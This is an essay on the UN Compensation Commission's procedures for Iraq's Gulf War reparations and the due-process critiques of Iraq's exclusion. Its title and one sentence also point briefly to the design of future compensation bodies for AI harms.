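# Due process and the UN Compensation Commission: Iraq's exclusion, its critics and its lessons for AI compensation bodies

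## The Commission and what its rules allowed Iraq to do

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Compensation Commission in 1991 to decide and pay claims for losses resulting from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait. The Commission received about 2.7 million claims from individuals, companies, governments and international organisations, finished deciding them in 2005, and awarded $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants. The money came from Iraq's oil exports, and the last payment went out in January 2022. The Commission was a mass claims programme, which decides very many similar claims by common rules instead of holding a separate trial for each.

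The claims were brought against Iraq, which had to pay them, but Iraq was not a party to the proceedings. Critics have argued that a political body judged Iraq with little notice, almost no hearing, no appeal and considerable secrecy. Defenders answer that liability was already settled, leaving only an administrative programme to get money to victims. The argument still matters now that the Commission has closed, because anyone who designs a compensation body has to decide how much say to give whoever pays. A body that compensated people for harm from artificial intelligence would have to decide this for AI developers or the states that host them.

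Both sides argue about due process, the legal term for the fairness of a procedure towards those whom its outcome binds. A usable breakdown comes from de Silva (2014), in *International Conflict Related Environmental Claims*, a doctoral thesis whose author had spent three years at the Commission processing environmental claims. A respondent has due process to the extent that it gets:

- notice of the claim, including the evidence behind it;
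- a chance to answer the claim and challenge that evidence;
- a hearing before an impartial decision-maker;
- legal counsel;
- reasons for the decision;
- review of the decision by someone independent.

De Silva treats these elements as matters of degree, so the more of them a party has, the more due process it has. On this view, assessing Iraq's treatment requires asking how much of each element it had, and for which claims, not just whether it had a trial.

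### What Iraq accepted in April 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. On 2 March 1991, after the fighting ended, the Security Council demanded in resolution 686 that Iraq accept in principle its liability for the resulting losses, and Iraq agreed the next day. On 3 April, in resolution 687, the Council reaffirmed that Iraq was liable under international law for any direct loss, damage or injury to foreign governments, nationals and corporations, including environmental damage. It also created a fund to pay compensation and a commission to administer it. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states to maintain or restore peace. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April, according to *Dispute System Design* (McGovern, 2009), an article by an American law professor who had helped the Commission design its procedures for individual claims.

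Iraq's acceptance settled that it owed compensation for direct losses, but the Commission still had to decide whether each loss was direct, whether the claimant had suffered it, and what it was worth. Large sums depended on these decisions, as claimants asked for $352.5 billion and received about 15 per cent of it. Debts that Iraq had incurred before 2 August 1990 fell outside the scheme, and the Council left creditors to pursue them through the normal channels. For a company that had been working in Iraq for years, the whole claim could depend on whether it was for an old debt or a war loss.

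### Three organs and six categories

The Governing Council, one of the Commission's three organs, set policy and made the final decision on every award. Its members were the same fifteen states that sat on the Security Council at the time, so the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China had permanent seats. Decisions needed nine votes and no state had a veto, but the Council adopted all 277 of its decisions by consensus. It met in private, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Governing Council* page, although non-member states could speak at the opening plenary meetings, and Iraq and Kuwait regularly did.

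The second organ was a set of panels, each made up of three commissioners who sat in their personal capacity and were experts in fields such as law, accountancy, insurance or environmental damage. The UN Secretary-General nominated the commissioners and the Governing Council appointed them. A panel reviewed a batch of claims and recommended an amount for each. The secretariat registered the claims, checked them and prepared them for the commissioners. At its height it had more than 300 staff, most of them lawyers, accountants and loss adjusters.

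The Governing Council sorted claims into six categories, lettered A to F. The table gives the UN Compensation Commission's final corrected figures, from its website, with subcategories totalled within E and within F. Claims for export guarantees and insurance, which spanned E and F, have their own row.

| Category | Claims for | Filed | Successful | Sought ($ million) | Awarded ($ million) | Share awarded |
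|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait (fixed sums) | 923,158 | 852,499 | 3,455 | 3,150 | 91% |
| B | Serious injury, or the death of a close relative (fixed sums) | 5,734 | 3,935 | 20 | 13 | 67% |
| C | Individual losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | 672,452 | 11,504 | 5,186 | 45% |
| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | 10,343 | 16,540 | 3,349 | 20% |
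| E | Companies and public enterprises | 6,571 | 4,048 | 78,736 | 26,298 | 33% |
| E/F | Export guarantees and insurance | 123 | 57 | 6,148 | 311 | 5% |
| F | Governments and international organisations, including environmental damage | 393 | 285 | 236,129 | 14,077 | 6% |
| Total | | 2,686,131 | 1,543,619 | 352,533 | 52,383 | 15% |

Categories A, B and C made up more than 99 per cent of the claims filed but only 16 per cent of the sum awarded. In the oil sector, a subcategory of E, 67 successful claims accounted for $21.5 billion, about two-fifths of what Iraq had to pay. Any rule that excluded Iraq from the claims in A, B and C therefore covered nearly all the claimants but little of the money. The rules for D, E and F governed most of what Iraq stood to lose.

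### Two claims from filing to payment

An Indian worker who fled Kuwait in August 1990 could not apply to the Commission directly. The Indian government collected such claims and filed them together under category A, electronically if it chose. Claimants did not have to prove how much leaving Kuwait had cost them, because the Governing Council had fixed the amounts in advance. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022), which carries the Commission's final report to the Security Council, gives these amounts as $2,500 for an individual and $5,000 for a family. McGovern puts the maximum at $8,000.

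The secretariat registered the claim, gave it a computer code and checked that it met the formal requirements, but nobody then examined it in depth. McGovern sets out the assumptions behind category A: that minimal proof was enough, that Iraq was responsible for any departure, that every departure had caused some harm, and that there could be no more claims than there had been foreigners in Iraq and Kuwait on the day of the invasion. The last assumption served as a check on the total number of claims, whereas a court would have checked each person's account. In the final report, the Governing Council defended the method by saying that detailed individual review was neither warranted nor feasible, because there were so many claims for such small sums and Iraq had accepted responsibility.

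A panel recommended the awards in batches and the Governing Council approved them. The Commission then sent the money to the Indian government, which had six months to pass it on and could keep up to 1.5 per cent for handling it, or $37.50 on a payment of $2,500. Small claims had priority, so each successful claimant in categories A, B and C received up to $2,500 before the Commission paid anyone in the other categories. By September 2000 it had paid in full all the category A and C claims that had arrived in the regular filing period.

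If the war stopped a foreign engineering company's work for an Iraqi ministry, the company's government filed the claim under category E, and the rules required individual review. The secretariat asked for missing documents and placed the claim in an instalment, a group of claims with similar facts and legal issues. A panel decided the common questions in the first instalment and applied the answers to the later ones. For each claim, it asked whether the loss resulted directly from the invasion, whether the company had really suffered it, and how large it was. The panel had six months, or twelve if the claim was "unusually large or complex", and the Governing Council could extend the time to eighteen. In 1996, the Governing Council appointed the panel of Audit, Abascal and Caron (1998) to review corporate claims, and one of the panel's reports covered just four companies.

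Iraq had been the company's customer and presumably had its own copy of the contract and its own record of what it had paid before August 1990. The rules made some allowance for this. In unusually large or complex claims, especially those in which Iraq had been a contracting party, a panel could, at its discretion, send Iraq the file, ask for written submissions and hold oral proceedings. For most claims, the commissioners found the documents they already had enough.

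The panel's recommendation went to the Governing Council with a brief statement of reasons. The Council could raise or lower the amount, and it could send a claim back for further review, though it never did. Construction and engineering companies from outside Kuwait sought $8.5 billion and were awarded $403 million. Those that won awards were paid in stages as oil money came in, first up to $100,000, then up to $5 million, then in further rounds of up to $10 million in the order the Council had approved the awards.

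The speed of payment depended on how much of its oil revenue Iraq had to give up. In 1991 the Security Council set a ceiling of 30 per cent of the value of oil exports. It cut the rate to 25 per cent in 2000, to leave more for the humanitarian needs of Iraqis, and to 5 per cent in 2003. At the end of 2014 Iraq asked to postpone its deposits while it fought the Islamic State group, and the Governing Council agreed, with Kuwait's support. Deposits resumed in 2018 on a schedule that Iraq had proposed and Kuwait had accepted. Iraq thus eventually negotiated the pace of payment much as any debtor state would. The fund that paid the awards also covered the Commission's running costs, which reached $426 million by 2022, so Iraq paid for the procedure as well. In 2005 the Governing Council decided that claimants would get neither interest nor the cost of preparing their claims, largely because the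 fund could not cover these.

### How notice of every claim became a quarterly summary

The first plan for the Commission gave Iraq more than it ended up with. In resolution 687 the Security Council told the Secretary-General to propose procedures within thirty days. His proposals came on 2 May 1991, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19 of Security Council Resolution* (1991). He described the Commission as "a political organ that performs an essentially fact-finding function", not a court or arbitral tribunal with parties appearing before it. It might act quasi-judicially only when resolving disputed claims. That description helps the Commission's defenders, but the Secretary-General also concluded, in the critics' favour, that the Commission's nature made it "all the more important that some element of due process" be built into the procedure.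 The commissioners were to provide it.

The Secretary-General proposed that Iraq be "informed of all claims" and have the right to present comments on them to the commissioners, within time limits set by the Governing Council or the panel. De Silva calls this full participation, which overstates Iraq's role. The Secretary-General also proposed a board of commissioners, guided by a modified version of the UN's standard arbitration rules, to hear complaints that a panel had made an error of law, procedure or fact. Only claimants could bring such a complaint, so Iraq could not challenge a decision even under this draft, the most favourable it ever saw.

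In the same report, the Secretary-General warned that the Commission would face tens of thousands of claims if individuals filed for themselves. It received millions, including about 1.24 million in a single category C filing from Egypt's central bank. A promise to tell Iraq about every claim would have been far easier to keep at the scale the report anticipated.

In resolution 692 of 20 May 1991, the Security Council established the Commission in accordance with the first part of the report, which covered organs and structure. The second part contained the claims procedure and Iraq's proposed right to comment, and the Council only directed the Governing Council to take these recommendations into account. Iraq's proposed right thus became one consideration among others for the Governing Council, which had the same members as the Security Council but gave none of them a veto.

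It is unclear why the Council did this, because it negotiated the text in private and the public record contains no discussion of the point. One innocent explanation is that fifteen busy delegations did not want to draft rules of procedure. De Silva gives this some weight but doubts that it explains everything, since the Council had asked for a draft procedure a few weeks earlier. In de Silva's reading, members disagreed about how much of a role Iraq should have, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France preferred to settle the matter where no permanent member could block them. They wanted quick payment for victims and allies, and the Americans in particular were thinking of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, where individual claims had waited for years. De Silva infers this from the countries' motives and the order of events, and no document proves it, although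 the year of argument that followed in the Governing Council suggests that the question was contentious.

The secretariat first drafted a separate set of rules for each category of claims. The Governing Council found this too cumbersome, and the secretariat then produced a single text for all categories. Council members had already asked for no oral hearings in categories A, B and C, decisions within six months on the documents alone for most claims in D, E and F, and extra submissions or hearings only for unusually large and complex claims. The first full draft, which circulated on 4 March 1992, met many of these requests. Discussion still centred on Iraq's role. Some members wanted Iraq to have no part in categories A, B and C, and pointed out that the Council's first decision, which set the criteria for those claims, did not mention Iraq.

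On 26 June 1992 the Governing Council adopted Decision 10. *Decision taken by the Governing Council of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (1992) consists almost entirely of an annex titled "Provisional rules for claims procedure". The rules were still called provisional for as long as the Commission existed. They gave Iraq the article 16 report instead of notice of all claims.

### What Iraq could see, say and contest

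An article 16 report was a quarterly summary that the Executive Secretary, the head of the secretariat, sent to the Governing Council. It listed the number of claims and, country by country, their categories and the total amounts sought, and it identified significant legal and factual issues that the claims raised. Iraq received a copy, as did every government and international organisation that had filed claims. The reports were short for such a caseload. The UN Compensation Commission's *Report in accordance with article 16 of the Provisional Rules for Claims* (1998), number 23 in the series, has 12 pages, and the next report, three months later, has 43. Both were restricted documents, closed to the public.

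Iraq would have seen the Indian worker's claim only as part of a total listed for India. This gave Iraq some notice, since it could see how large its exposure was and roughly what sort of claims made it up, but not who was claiming or on what evidence. The rules gave Iraq no access to the claim documents for individual losses. It could see the documents for the larger corporate and government claims only if the panel allowed it.

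Iraq could reply to an article 16 report in writing. According to Gaffey, the invitation to send further information and views covered categories D, E and F. The secretariat passed the replies to the panel with the claims. A respondent in that position can argue about questions of principle, such as which kinds of loss count as direct or whether a government can recover the cost of a study of environmental damage, but it cannot easily say that a particular invoice is false when it has not seen the invoice.

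Panels also decided whether to hold hearings, and Iraq had no automatic right to one. The 1992 rules allowed a panel to hold oral proceedings and take a written response from Iraq in the larger corporate and government claims, but de Silva reports that very few panels did so. The panel for environmental claims was the notable exception, and changes to the rules and to practice from 2000 expanded Iraq's role further.

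Iraq's delegates also addressed the Governing Council, circulated working papers there, and met the Council's president and the Executive Secretary. The Commission's final report cites these contacts, along with the written and oral submissions, as evidence that Iraq had various opportunities to make its views known and could even rebut aspects of claims. That is accurate for the Commission's life as a whole, but the report does not distinguish the early years from the later ones. De Silva does, and calls Iraq's participation before 1998 severely limited. Iraq could tell the Council's fifteen governments that the oil levy was too high or the procedure unfair, but this was a poor substitute for answering a claim, because the commissioners were the ones who read the claims.

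Neither claimants nor Iraq could appeal an award or have it reviewed once the Governing Council had approved it. The Secretary-General's board for claimants' complaints had therefore been dropped, as had Iraq's right to hear of every claim. Iraq could still read the reasons for awards, because the Commission published the Governing Council's decisions and the panels' reports, leaving out the names of individual claimants and anything that a panel considered confidential or privileged.

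An award could still be changed only under article 41 of the rules, which allowed corrections for computational, clerical, typographical "or other errors". The UN Compensation Commission lists 38 reports on such corrections, the last from June 2007. In 2003 the Commission discovered that some people, mainly in categories A and C, had received more than one award for the same loss. After a search, it identified $82.9 million in duplicate and excessive awards across 30,000 claims. It corrected the awards under article 41 and tried to get the money back through the governments that had distributed it. It recovered or offset part of the sum and wrote off the last $30.1 million, about 0.06 per cent of everything it had awarded.

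That figure counts the errors the Commission found in its own search. Outsiders can no longer repeat that search, because under the UN's archiving rules the Commission disposed of each claim file seven years after it had paid the award in full. By the time of the final report in 2022, the seven years had passed for every file except the one for the largest award.

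## The objection that a political body judged Iraq

Fairer rules would have met many of the complaints about the Commission, but not the most basic one, which is that the Security Council had no power to create it. Graefrath (1995), in *Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council*, made this case in full. Graefrath, a German jurist, had been a member of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law. He agreed that Iraq owed reparation for the invasion and that the Security Council could say so. He denied that it could decide how much Iraq owed, and to whom. His argument has four steps:

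1. Chapter VII gives the Security Council a policing function. It can stop the fighting or remove a threat to peace, so that the states concerned can then settle their dispute.
2. Deciding individual reparation claims is part of settling the dispute. The Council may recommend a settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but it cannot impose one.
3. The Commission was a subsidiary organ of the Council, and a subsidiary organ cannot hold a power that its parent lacks.
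4. Article 25 of the Charter obliges states to carry out Council decisions that accord with the Charter. The Commission's decisions did not, so they did not bind Iraq.

Graefrath wanted Iraq to negotiate a lump sum with the claimant states, as the losing side did in the peace treaties after the Second World War. Each government would then have divided its share among its own citizens and companies, and any dispute between states would have gone to a court or arbitrators that both sides accepted.

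Governments had raised the same objection in 1991. Cuba voted against Security Council resolution 687 and Yemen abstained, and both argued that the Council was not the right body to decide compensation. Yemen's delegate asked whether "a neutral party" should decide such claims. On 27 May, a week after resolution 692 established the Commission, Iraq's foreign minister protested that the Council's responsibility for peace gave it no authority to create a judicial body. He wanted the International Court of Justice to deal with reparations.

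### Whether deciding claims can keep the peace

Some of Graefrath's best evidence comes from two states that later sponsored the scheme. In 1976 the Security Council called on South Africa to compensate Angola for an invasion, and the United Kingdom and France objected even to that. The British delegate said, "The Security Council is not a court of law," and the French delegate agreed. Pakistan's delegate answered that the Council had found only that compensation was due and had left the amount to a court. Fifteen years later, the United Kingdom and France co-sponsored a resolution that set up a process for deciding amounts.

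The Council had kept to Pakistan's distinction in the meantime. It called for compensation for Zambia in 1979 and Lesotho in 1982, and in 1981 it found that Iraq itself was entitled to redress for an Israeli attack, but it did not set a sum in any of these cases. The International Court of Justice similarly held in 1980 that Iran owed reparation for the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. It left the two governments to agree on the amount and said it would decide if they could not.

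These cases show that the Commission was new, as its supporters agree. McGovern, for example, calls it the first compensation system set up under Chapter VII. But the cases do not show that it was unlawful, since the Council may have had a power that it had never used. Earlier practice was also less consistent than Graefrath suggests. When the Council demanded in 1970 that Portugal compensate Guinea for an armed attack, it asked the Secretary-General to help Guinea assess the damage.

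Graefrath's case is weaker on the wording of the Charter. Article 41 lists measures short of force that the Council may take, such as cutting trade or diplomatic relations, and he concedes that the list is not exhaustive. Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer whom he quotes, thought the aim of restoring peace allowed "almost any action" reasonably related to security in the Gulf. Graefrath replies that on this reading the Council could order anything by calling it a peace measure. The difference between recommending a settlement and enforcing one would disappear, and the only check on the Council would be the veto of its permanent members.

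He is right that the power must end somewhere, but it is hard to argue that all compensation falls outside it. Payne's *Legal liability for environmental damage* traces the war to a conflict over shared oil deposits, and if Kuwait had been left to collect its losses from Iraq on its own, the two might well have come into conflict again. The American, British, French and Chinese delegates said in the debate on resolution 687 that peace in the region required some mechanism for reparations. The connection to peace is much weaker for a foreign contractor's unpaid invoice, and it is hard to see how peace in the Gulf depended on the Security Council's own subsidiary deciding whether that invoice was genuine.

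Hazel Fox, a British international lawyer, made a similar distinction in a 1992 conference paper that Graefrath quotes extensively. She accepted that Chapter VII might cover the creation of the Commission and its fund, but argued that deciding the claims fell under Chapter VI and needed a separate body or procedure. Her position is easier to defend than Graefrath's because it challenges only who decided the claims, not Iraq's liability or the levy on its oil.

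Later writers have not all agreed with Graefrath. Open Society Foundations' *UN Entities' Powers to Establish Administrative Reparations Programs* (2022), a briefing paper on the war in Yemen, holds that the Security Council can in theory set up a reparations programme once it has found a threat to peace. The General Assembly would need the consent of the states concerned. The paper treats the veto, a more political than legal limit, as the main obstacle to Security Council action.

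### Whether the Council could delegate a power it lacked

International judges have rejected an argument similar to the one about subsidiary organs. The General Assembly has no judicial powers, yet in 1954 the International Court of Justice held that it could create a tribunal for disputes with UN staff and that the tribunal's judgments bound the Assembly. The Court reasoned that the Assembly was exercising its power to regulate staff relations, not delegating a judicial function of its own. In October 1995 the appeals judges of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used similar reasoning to uphold the Security Council's creation of their tribunal.

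On that reasoning, the Security Council could create a claims body without having the power to judge claims itself, as long as it had the power to restore peace and good reason to think the body would help. But both precedents concerned bodies whose judges decided cases themselves. At the Commission, fifteen governments made the final decision on every award, so the precedents would support an independent claims tribunal better than they support the Commission.

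Even if the Council exceeded its powers, Iraq was not necessarily free to ignore the awards. Graefrath saw that the Council might be unable to do its work if every state could decide for itself which Council decisions were lawful, but that the limits in the Charter would mean little if no one could review those decisions. He proposed that a state should be able to challenge a decision, and that the General Assembly could then ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The state might suspend compliance until the Court answered, except in emergencies such as active fighting or genocide. The Assembly never asked for an opinion on the Commission, so no court ruled on his argument.

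### What Iraq's acceptance was worth

Defenders of the scheme also answer that Iraq agreed to it. In May 1991, the Secretary-General cited Iraq's acceptance of resolution 687 when he explained the legal basis for its payments. Fox, too, regarded consent as a valid basis. The president of the Security Council treated Iraq's acceptance as irrevocable and unconditional, although Iraq had called the terms unjust when it accepted them.

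Graefrath replies that Iraq accepted liability in principle, and that nobody can consent to a procedure that does not yet exist. The Governing Council did adopt the claims rules more than a year after Iraq's acceptance, which supports his point. But he goes too far when he reads the acceptance as only a willingness to negotiate with the claimant states. Resolution 687 already provided for a commission, so Iraq knew that an international body would assess the claims, although it could not have known that this body would send it only quarterly summaries.

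Iraq also had little freedom to refuse. It had just lost a war to Kuwait's allies, and the Security Council's authorisation for them to use "all necessary means" was still in force. The trade embargo also remained, and any permanent member could veto its removal. Graefrath denied that the Council could lawfully use force or sanctions to collect reparations, but Iraq could hardly risk relying on that argument.

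Such pressure does not necessarily make an acceptance void. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a threat of force invalidates a treaty only if the threat violates the UN Charter, and the Security Council had authorised the campaign to free Kuwait. Resolution 687 was not a treaty, but the same principle seems reasonable here. Few peace terms would be valid under a stricter rule, because the losing side seldom has a real choice. Iraq's acceptance is good evidence that it was bound to pay for direct losses, but does little to show that it thought the claims procedure fair.

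Iraq's consent also gives the Commission's defenders limited support. They do not need it if Chapter VII authorised the Commission. If Chapter VII did not, the whole scheme rests on an agreement made under threat. Fox added that a state which consents to an international settlement process is entitled, at the very least, to give its view of the law and the facts. Using Iraq's consent to justify the Commission therefore strengthens Iraq's case for a hearing.

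A defeated state that pays compensation normally gets a final settlement of the claims against it, but Iraq did not. In the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, for example, the Allied powers declared that the agreed terms covered all their claims and those of their citizens, with stated exceptions. The Commission did not have exclusive jurisdiction, so a claimant could also sue Iraq in a national court. The Governing Council tried to prevent double payment by asking governments about such lawsuits and deducting what claimants had already received. Graefrath doubted that this protected Iraq, because Iraq would have to prove that it had already paid a claimant whose name the Commission had never given it.

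### What thirty years of payment proves

A more practical reply to Graefrath is that the Commission eventually paid every award in full, by which time the levy on Iraq's oil exports had fallen to 3 per cent, according to the introduction to *Governing Council Decision 277*. One might expect a scheme without legal authority to have broken down long before then, especially one that needed dozens of governments to collect claims and distribute money.

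The compensation scheme nearly broke down in its first years. Iraq would not export oil on the UN's terms, and in October 1992 the Security Council ordered states holding frozen proceeds from Iraqi oil to hand them over, with 30 per cent going to the compensation fund. China abstained because it thought the seizure raised complicated questions of law and sovereignty. *Between Iraq and a Hard Place* (Owen 1998) reports that by 1998 the Commission had approved about $6 billion in claims but paid only a little over $730 million. *International Claims Commissions*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), contrasts the resistance of Saddam Hussein's government with the cooperation of a later one.

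Iraq's payments are weak evidence of consent. In the 1990s the Security Council controlled the oil revenue and took the compensation before Iraq could spend the rest. The governments that came after Saddam Hussein had reasons to pay whatever they thought of the law, including better relations with Kuwait and an end to UN measures. The claimant states also cooperated, and about 80 had filed claims by the time Graefrath wrote, but he pointed out that governments receiving money had little reason to object. This cooperation counts against his prediction that the scheme offered Iraq no incentive to take part and could not finally settle the matter, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the Council had the power to impose the scheme.

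### Whether the deciders were independent

In its letter of May 1991, Iraq made another complaint, which would hold even if the Security Council had every power it claimed. Its foreign minister wrote that the Security Council had made the Commission "an adversary of Iraq" and also "an arbitrator in its affairs". He expected the Governing Council to decide compensation according to its members' interests.

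Those members had all taken a position on the invasion, or represented a body that had. According to Owen, the Security Council condemned it on the first day by 14 votes to none, with Yemen abstaining. Having taken a position is a weak objection by itself, because a court that has found a defendant liable may go on to assess the damages. It is a more serious objection that some members had a financial stake in the result. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had fought Iraq, held permanent seats on the Governing Council, and had citizens and companies with claims before it.

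The Governing Council also wrote the law that it applied. It decided which losses counted as direct, what evidence was enough and how much certain losses were worth. Charles Brower, an American judge and arbitrator whom Graefrath quotes, objected that by setting fixed payments for people who had left Iraq or Kuwait, the Governing Council had in effect created an "irrebuttable presumption" that each of them had been unlawfully expelled, no matter why they had actually left. Commissioners could not correct this, because their job was to apply the Governing Council's criteria. They could turn to other rules of international law only "where necessary".

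However, some of the Governing Council's decisions went against its members' interests. It refused compensation for losses caused by the trade embargo, which had hurt businesses in many countries. It also excluded members of the coalition's armed forces from compensation for their part in military operations, except in cases such as the mistreatment of prisoners of war. These would have been odd decisions for the three Western members to accept if they had simply been using the Commission to pass their costs to Iraq.

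Crook notes in *The United Nations Compensation Commission* that even the early rules passed by consensus. Crook was an insider who worked at the American mission in Geneva, but the consensus is significant because Cuba and Yemen, which held seats until the end of 1991, had both denied that the Security Council could decide reparation claims. Neither blocked the first criteria for doing so. Consensus reached in private is still hard to interpret. It may reflect agreement, or only the objector's knowledge that nine other members could outvote it.

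The panels were supposed to put some distance between these governments and the claims, but Fox did not think they could. She argued that commissioners had "no independent status" because they had no security of tenure and the Governing Council appointed them for specific tasks and terms. Such terms would "ensure a subordinate role". Graefrath added that the secretariat in practice wrote the panels' recommendations, since three people could not get through thousands of files in the time allowed.

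The 1992 rules did contain several protections. The Secretary-General chose the nominees, so the Governing Council could not put forward its own candidates. Commissioners could not have a financial interest in the claims before them, and could not advise or represent any claimant while they served. They had to disclose any relationship that might cast doubt on their impartiality and keep that disclosure up to date. Each declared that they would act independently and impartially, and each had the legal immunities of a UN expert on mission.

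These rules dealt well with commissioners who had ties to a claimant, but did little about Fox's worry that a commissioner might want another appointment from the Governing Council. They also gave Iraq no part in choosing the commissioners who assessed the claims against it. By contrast, Iran appointed three of the nine judges at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, the United States appointed three, and the other three came from third countries.

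One test of the panels' independence is how often the Governing Council overruled them. The Council never sent a claim back, but it is less clear how often it raised or lowered an amount. If it rarely did, it could have been respecting the panels' judgment, or the panels could have followed its criteria so closely that it had nothing to correct. The panels' deep cuts to corporate and government claims at least show that they were not working for the claimants.

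In a 1992 article that Graefrath cites, the French international lawyer Brigitte Stern observed that a political organ was in charge of enforcing Iraq's responsibility, which departed from earlier arbitral precedents. But she thought the commissioners might bring some objectivity, and she called the result a "système hybride", part political settlement and part arbitration under international law. *The UN Compensation Commission* (1998), an article on the Commission's legitimacy, also describes a hybrid, but of an administrative claims procedure and an international tribunal. Both descriptions fit the Commission's work better than Graefrath's picture of panels under the Governing Council's command, although the political side had final authority.

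### The comparison with Versailles

In 1992, Elyse Garmise compared the Commission with the Reparation Commission that the victors of the First World War created under the Treaty of Versailles. In both cases, she wrote, the defeated state had to accept moral and financial responsibility for most of the damage. A multinational commission on which it had no seat then evaluated claims from each government and set the level of payments. Garmise agreed that the Charter gives the Security Council no specific power over war claims, but she saw some justification for UN involvement, partly because the International Court of Justice works slowly.

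Graefrath found two more parallels. Iraq, like Germany in 1919, had to accept a debt without knowing its size. Germany learned the total in 1921 and Iraq in 2005. Both states faced coercion if they failed to pay. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 after the Reparation Commission declared Germany in default. The Security Council threatened to reimpose its ban on Iraq's oil exports.

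Iraq's liability had a different legal basis from Germany's. International law did not prohibit war in 1914, as Graefrath himself points out, so Germany's liability depended on a treaty that the victors had dictated. By 1990 the UN Charter had outlawed aggression, and Iraq would have owed reparation even without a Security Council resolution. The Reparation Commission consisted of delegates from the victorious powers, whereas ten of the Governing Council's fifteen seats rotated among states, many of which had not fought Iraq.

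Iraq's payments also worked differently from Germany's. Iraq owed a share of its oil revenue, so it paid less when prices fell, and both the share and the timetable could be changed. Germany effectively stopped paying reparations when Hitler came to power, and Graefrath warned that the Iraqi scheme was repeating the mistake made with Germany. He turned out to be wrong on this point, since Iraq paid the whole sum and its relations with Kuwait improved while it was paying.

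The comparison is strongest on the exclusion of the state that paid, which was Garmise's main concern. On paper, Iraq had less right to be heard than Germany. Article 233 of the Treaty of Versailles required the Reparation Commission to give the German government "a just opportunity to be heard" on the claims. The UN Compensation Commission's rules gave Iraq no such right.

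## The objections about notice, hearing, appeal and secrecy

Even someone who accepts that the Security Council had the power to create the Commission may object to how the Commission treated Iraq. Michael Schneider, a partner at the Geneva law firm Lalive, set out the objections to its procedure in *How Fair and Efficient is the United Nations Compensation Commission System?* (1998), published in the *Journal of International Arbitration*. He was not a neutral observer. *Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions* (Gordon, 2016) calls him Iraq's legal counsel, and *The war for compensation* (Timmis), a newspaper report from early 2003, says he was advising Iraq on environmental claims.

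Schneider told Timmis that everyone would agree on the need for an international forum to settle reparations, but he objected that "nowhere do you have unilateral procedures to determine the debt of a sovereign nation". The Reparation Commission of 1919 is close to a counterexample, and Schneider himself compared it with the UN Compensation Commission. His more specific complaints are easier to check against the UN commission's rules and practice, and they are largely accurate.

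### Notice, evidence and a single comment

According to Gordon's summary of the article, Schneider complained that Iraq had no right to be told of the claims against it. In some cases, Iraq had still not been notified years after the claimant had filed. Its only regular notice came from the article 16 reports, which described the issues in a claim without identifying the claimant. An environmental claim might appear as a government's claim for damage to its desert ecosystem. Iraq could not tell whether the desert was in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia or Iran, so it could hardly answer the claim. The reports also came early, when the staff might not yet have found all the important issues.

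The secretariat's draft of March 1992 would have given Iraq much more information. For corporate and government claims, Iraq would have received each claimant's name, each element of the loss and the amount sought, along with legal briefs and supporting documents "where appropriate". It would have had 180 days to comment. For individual claims, it would have received a summary and had 60 days to comment.

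The United States thought this gave Iraq an unnecessarily prominent role and proposed periodic reports instead. Its first version invited views only from claimant governments and international organisations. Carlos Alzamora, the Peruvian diplomat who was the Commission's first Executive Secretary, then appealed to the Governing Council not to exclude Iraq, for the sake of transparency. A later American version let Iraq respond too. But the Governing Council changed "comments" to "additional information and views" in the final text, apparently because "comments" sounded too much like a right to be heard.

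Schneider also objected that Iraq could comment only once. That was true of most claims, although a panel could ask for more comments in a large one. The Governing Council had considered letting claimants answer Iraq's comments and letting Iraq reply, but decided that such exchanges would not work in a closed procedure. Iraq used some of its limited space to challenge the Security Council's power to create the Commission, and did so in every response to an article 16 report. This gave some support to members who feared that a larger role for Iraq would mean endless argument.

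Iraq also had no right to see the evidence. Of the fifteen panels that had recommended awards by February 2000, thirteen had sent Iraq either no claim files or only those for selected large and complex claims. Iraq filed a defence every time it received a claim file, so there is little reason to think it would have ignored the others.

Iraq's exclusion from the individual claims had at least one exception. In 1996 the Executive Secretary told the Governing Council that Iraq was preparing a response to the claims of 1.2 million Egyptian workers, according to a letter published by the United Nations (1996). A panel was considering the merits of these claims together, so Iraq could address their common questions without investigating each worker's claim. The case shows that the Commission could hear Iraq on a very large group of small claims when it chose to.

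### A hearing without a paid defence

Few panels held hearings, and one of those hearings shows how little they could help a respondent that was not ready. In 1996 a panel heard the Kuwait Oil Company's claim for the cost of putting out its oil-well fires. The panel had asked both the company and Iraq for documents and written submissions. From 12 to 17 July, its team in Kuwait checked accounts and invoices that the company had not submitted to the Commission.

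Just before the hearing opened in Geneva on 29 July, Iraq asked for a postponement and more time to prepare its legal defence. The panel's report (United Nations, 1996) says the Iraqis attended as "observers under protest" until 31 July, when the panel refused the request. The hearing ended the next day. The panel had some reason to refuse, because the request came very late and Iraq had already filed submissions. But the inspection in Kuwait had finished only twelve days before the hearing, so Iraq had at most that long to study the inspectors' findings before it opened.

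Iraq also had trouble paying for a defence. Much of its money abroad was frozen, the UN controlled the proceeds of its oil sales, and Timmis reports that an embargo barred Iraq from retaining advisers except on the few occasions when it could comment on claims. On 26 July, three days before the hearing, Iraq asked the Governing Council to recognise its right to choose its own lawyers and experts. It wanted to pay them from its own funds, which the Commission would administer. It also asked for new rules that would let it participate fully in the claims procedure.

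The Governing Council avoided a direct answer to the application, although Timmis writes that the Commission rejected it. It said it welcomed effective Iraqi participation within the existing rules, but it referred the issue to the Security Council and postponed its own decision. In September 2000 the Security Council agreed that the procedures needed a review and left the Governing Council to carry it out. The Governing Council did not release money for Iraq's defence until June 2001, and then only for the environmental claims.

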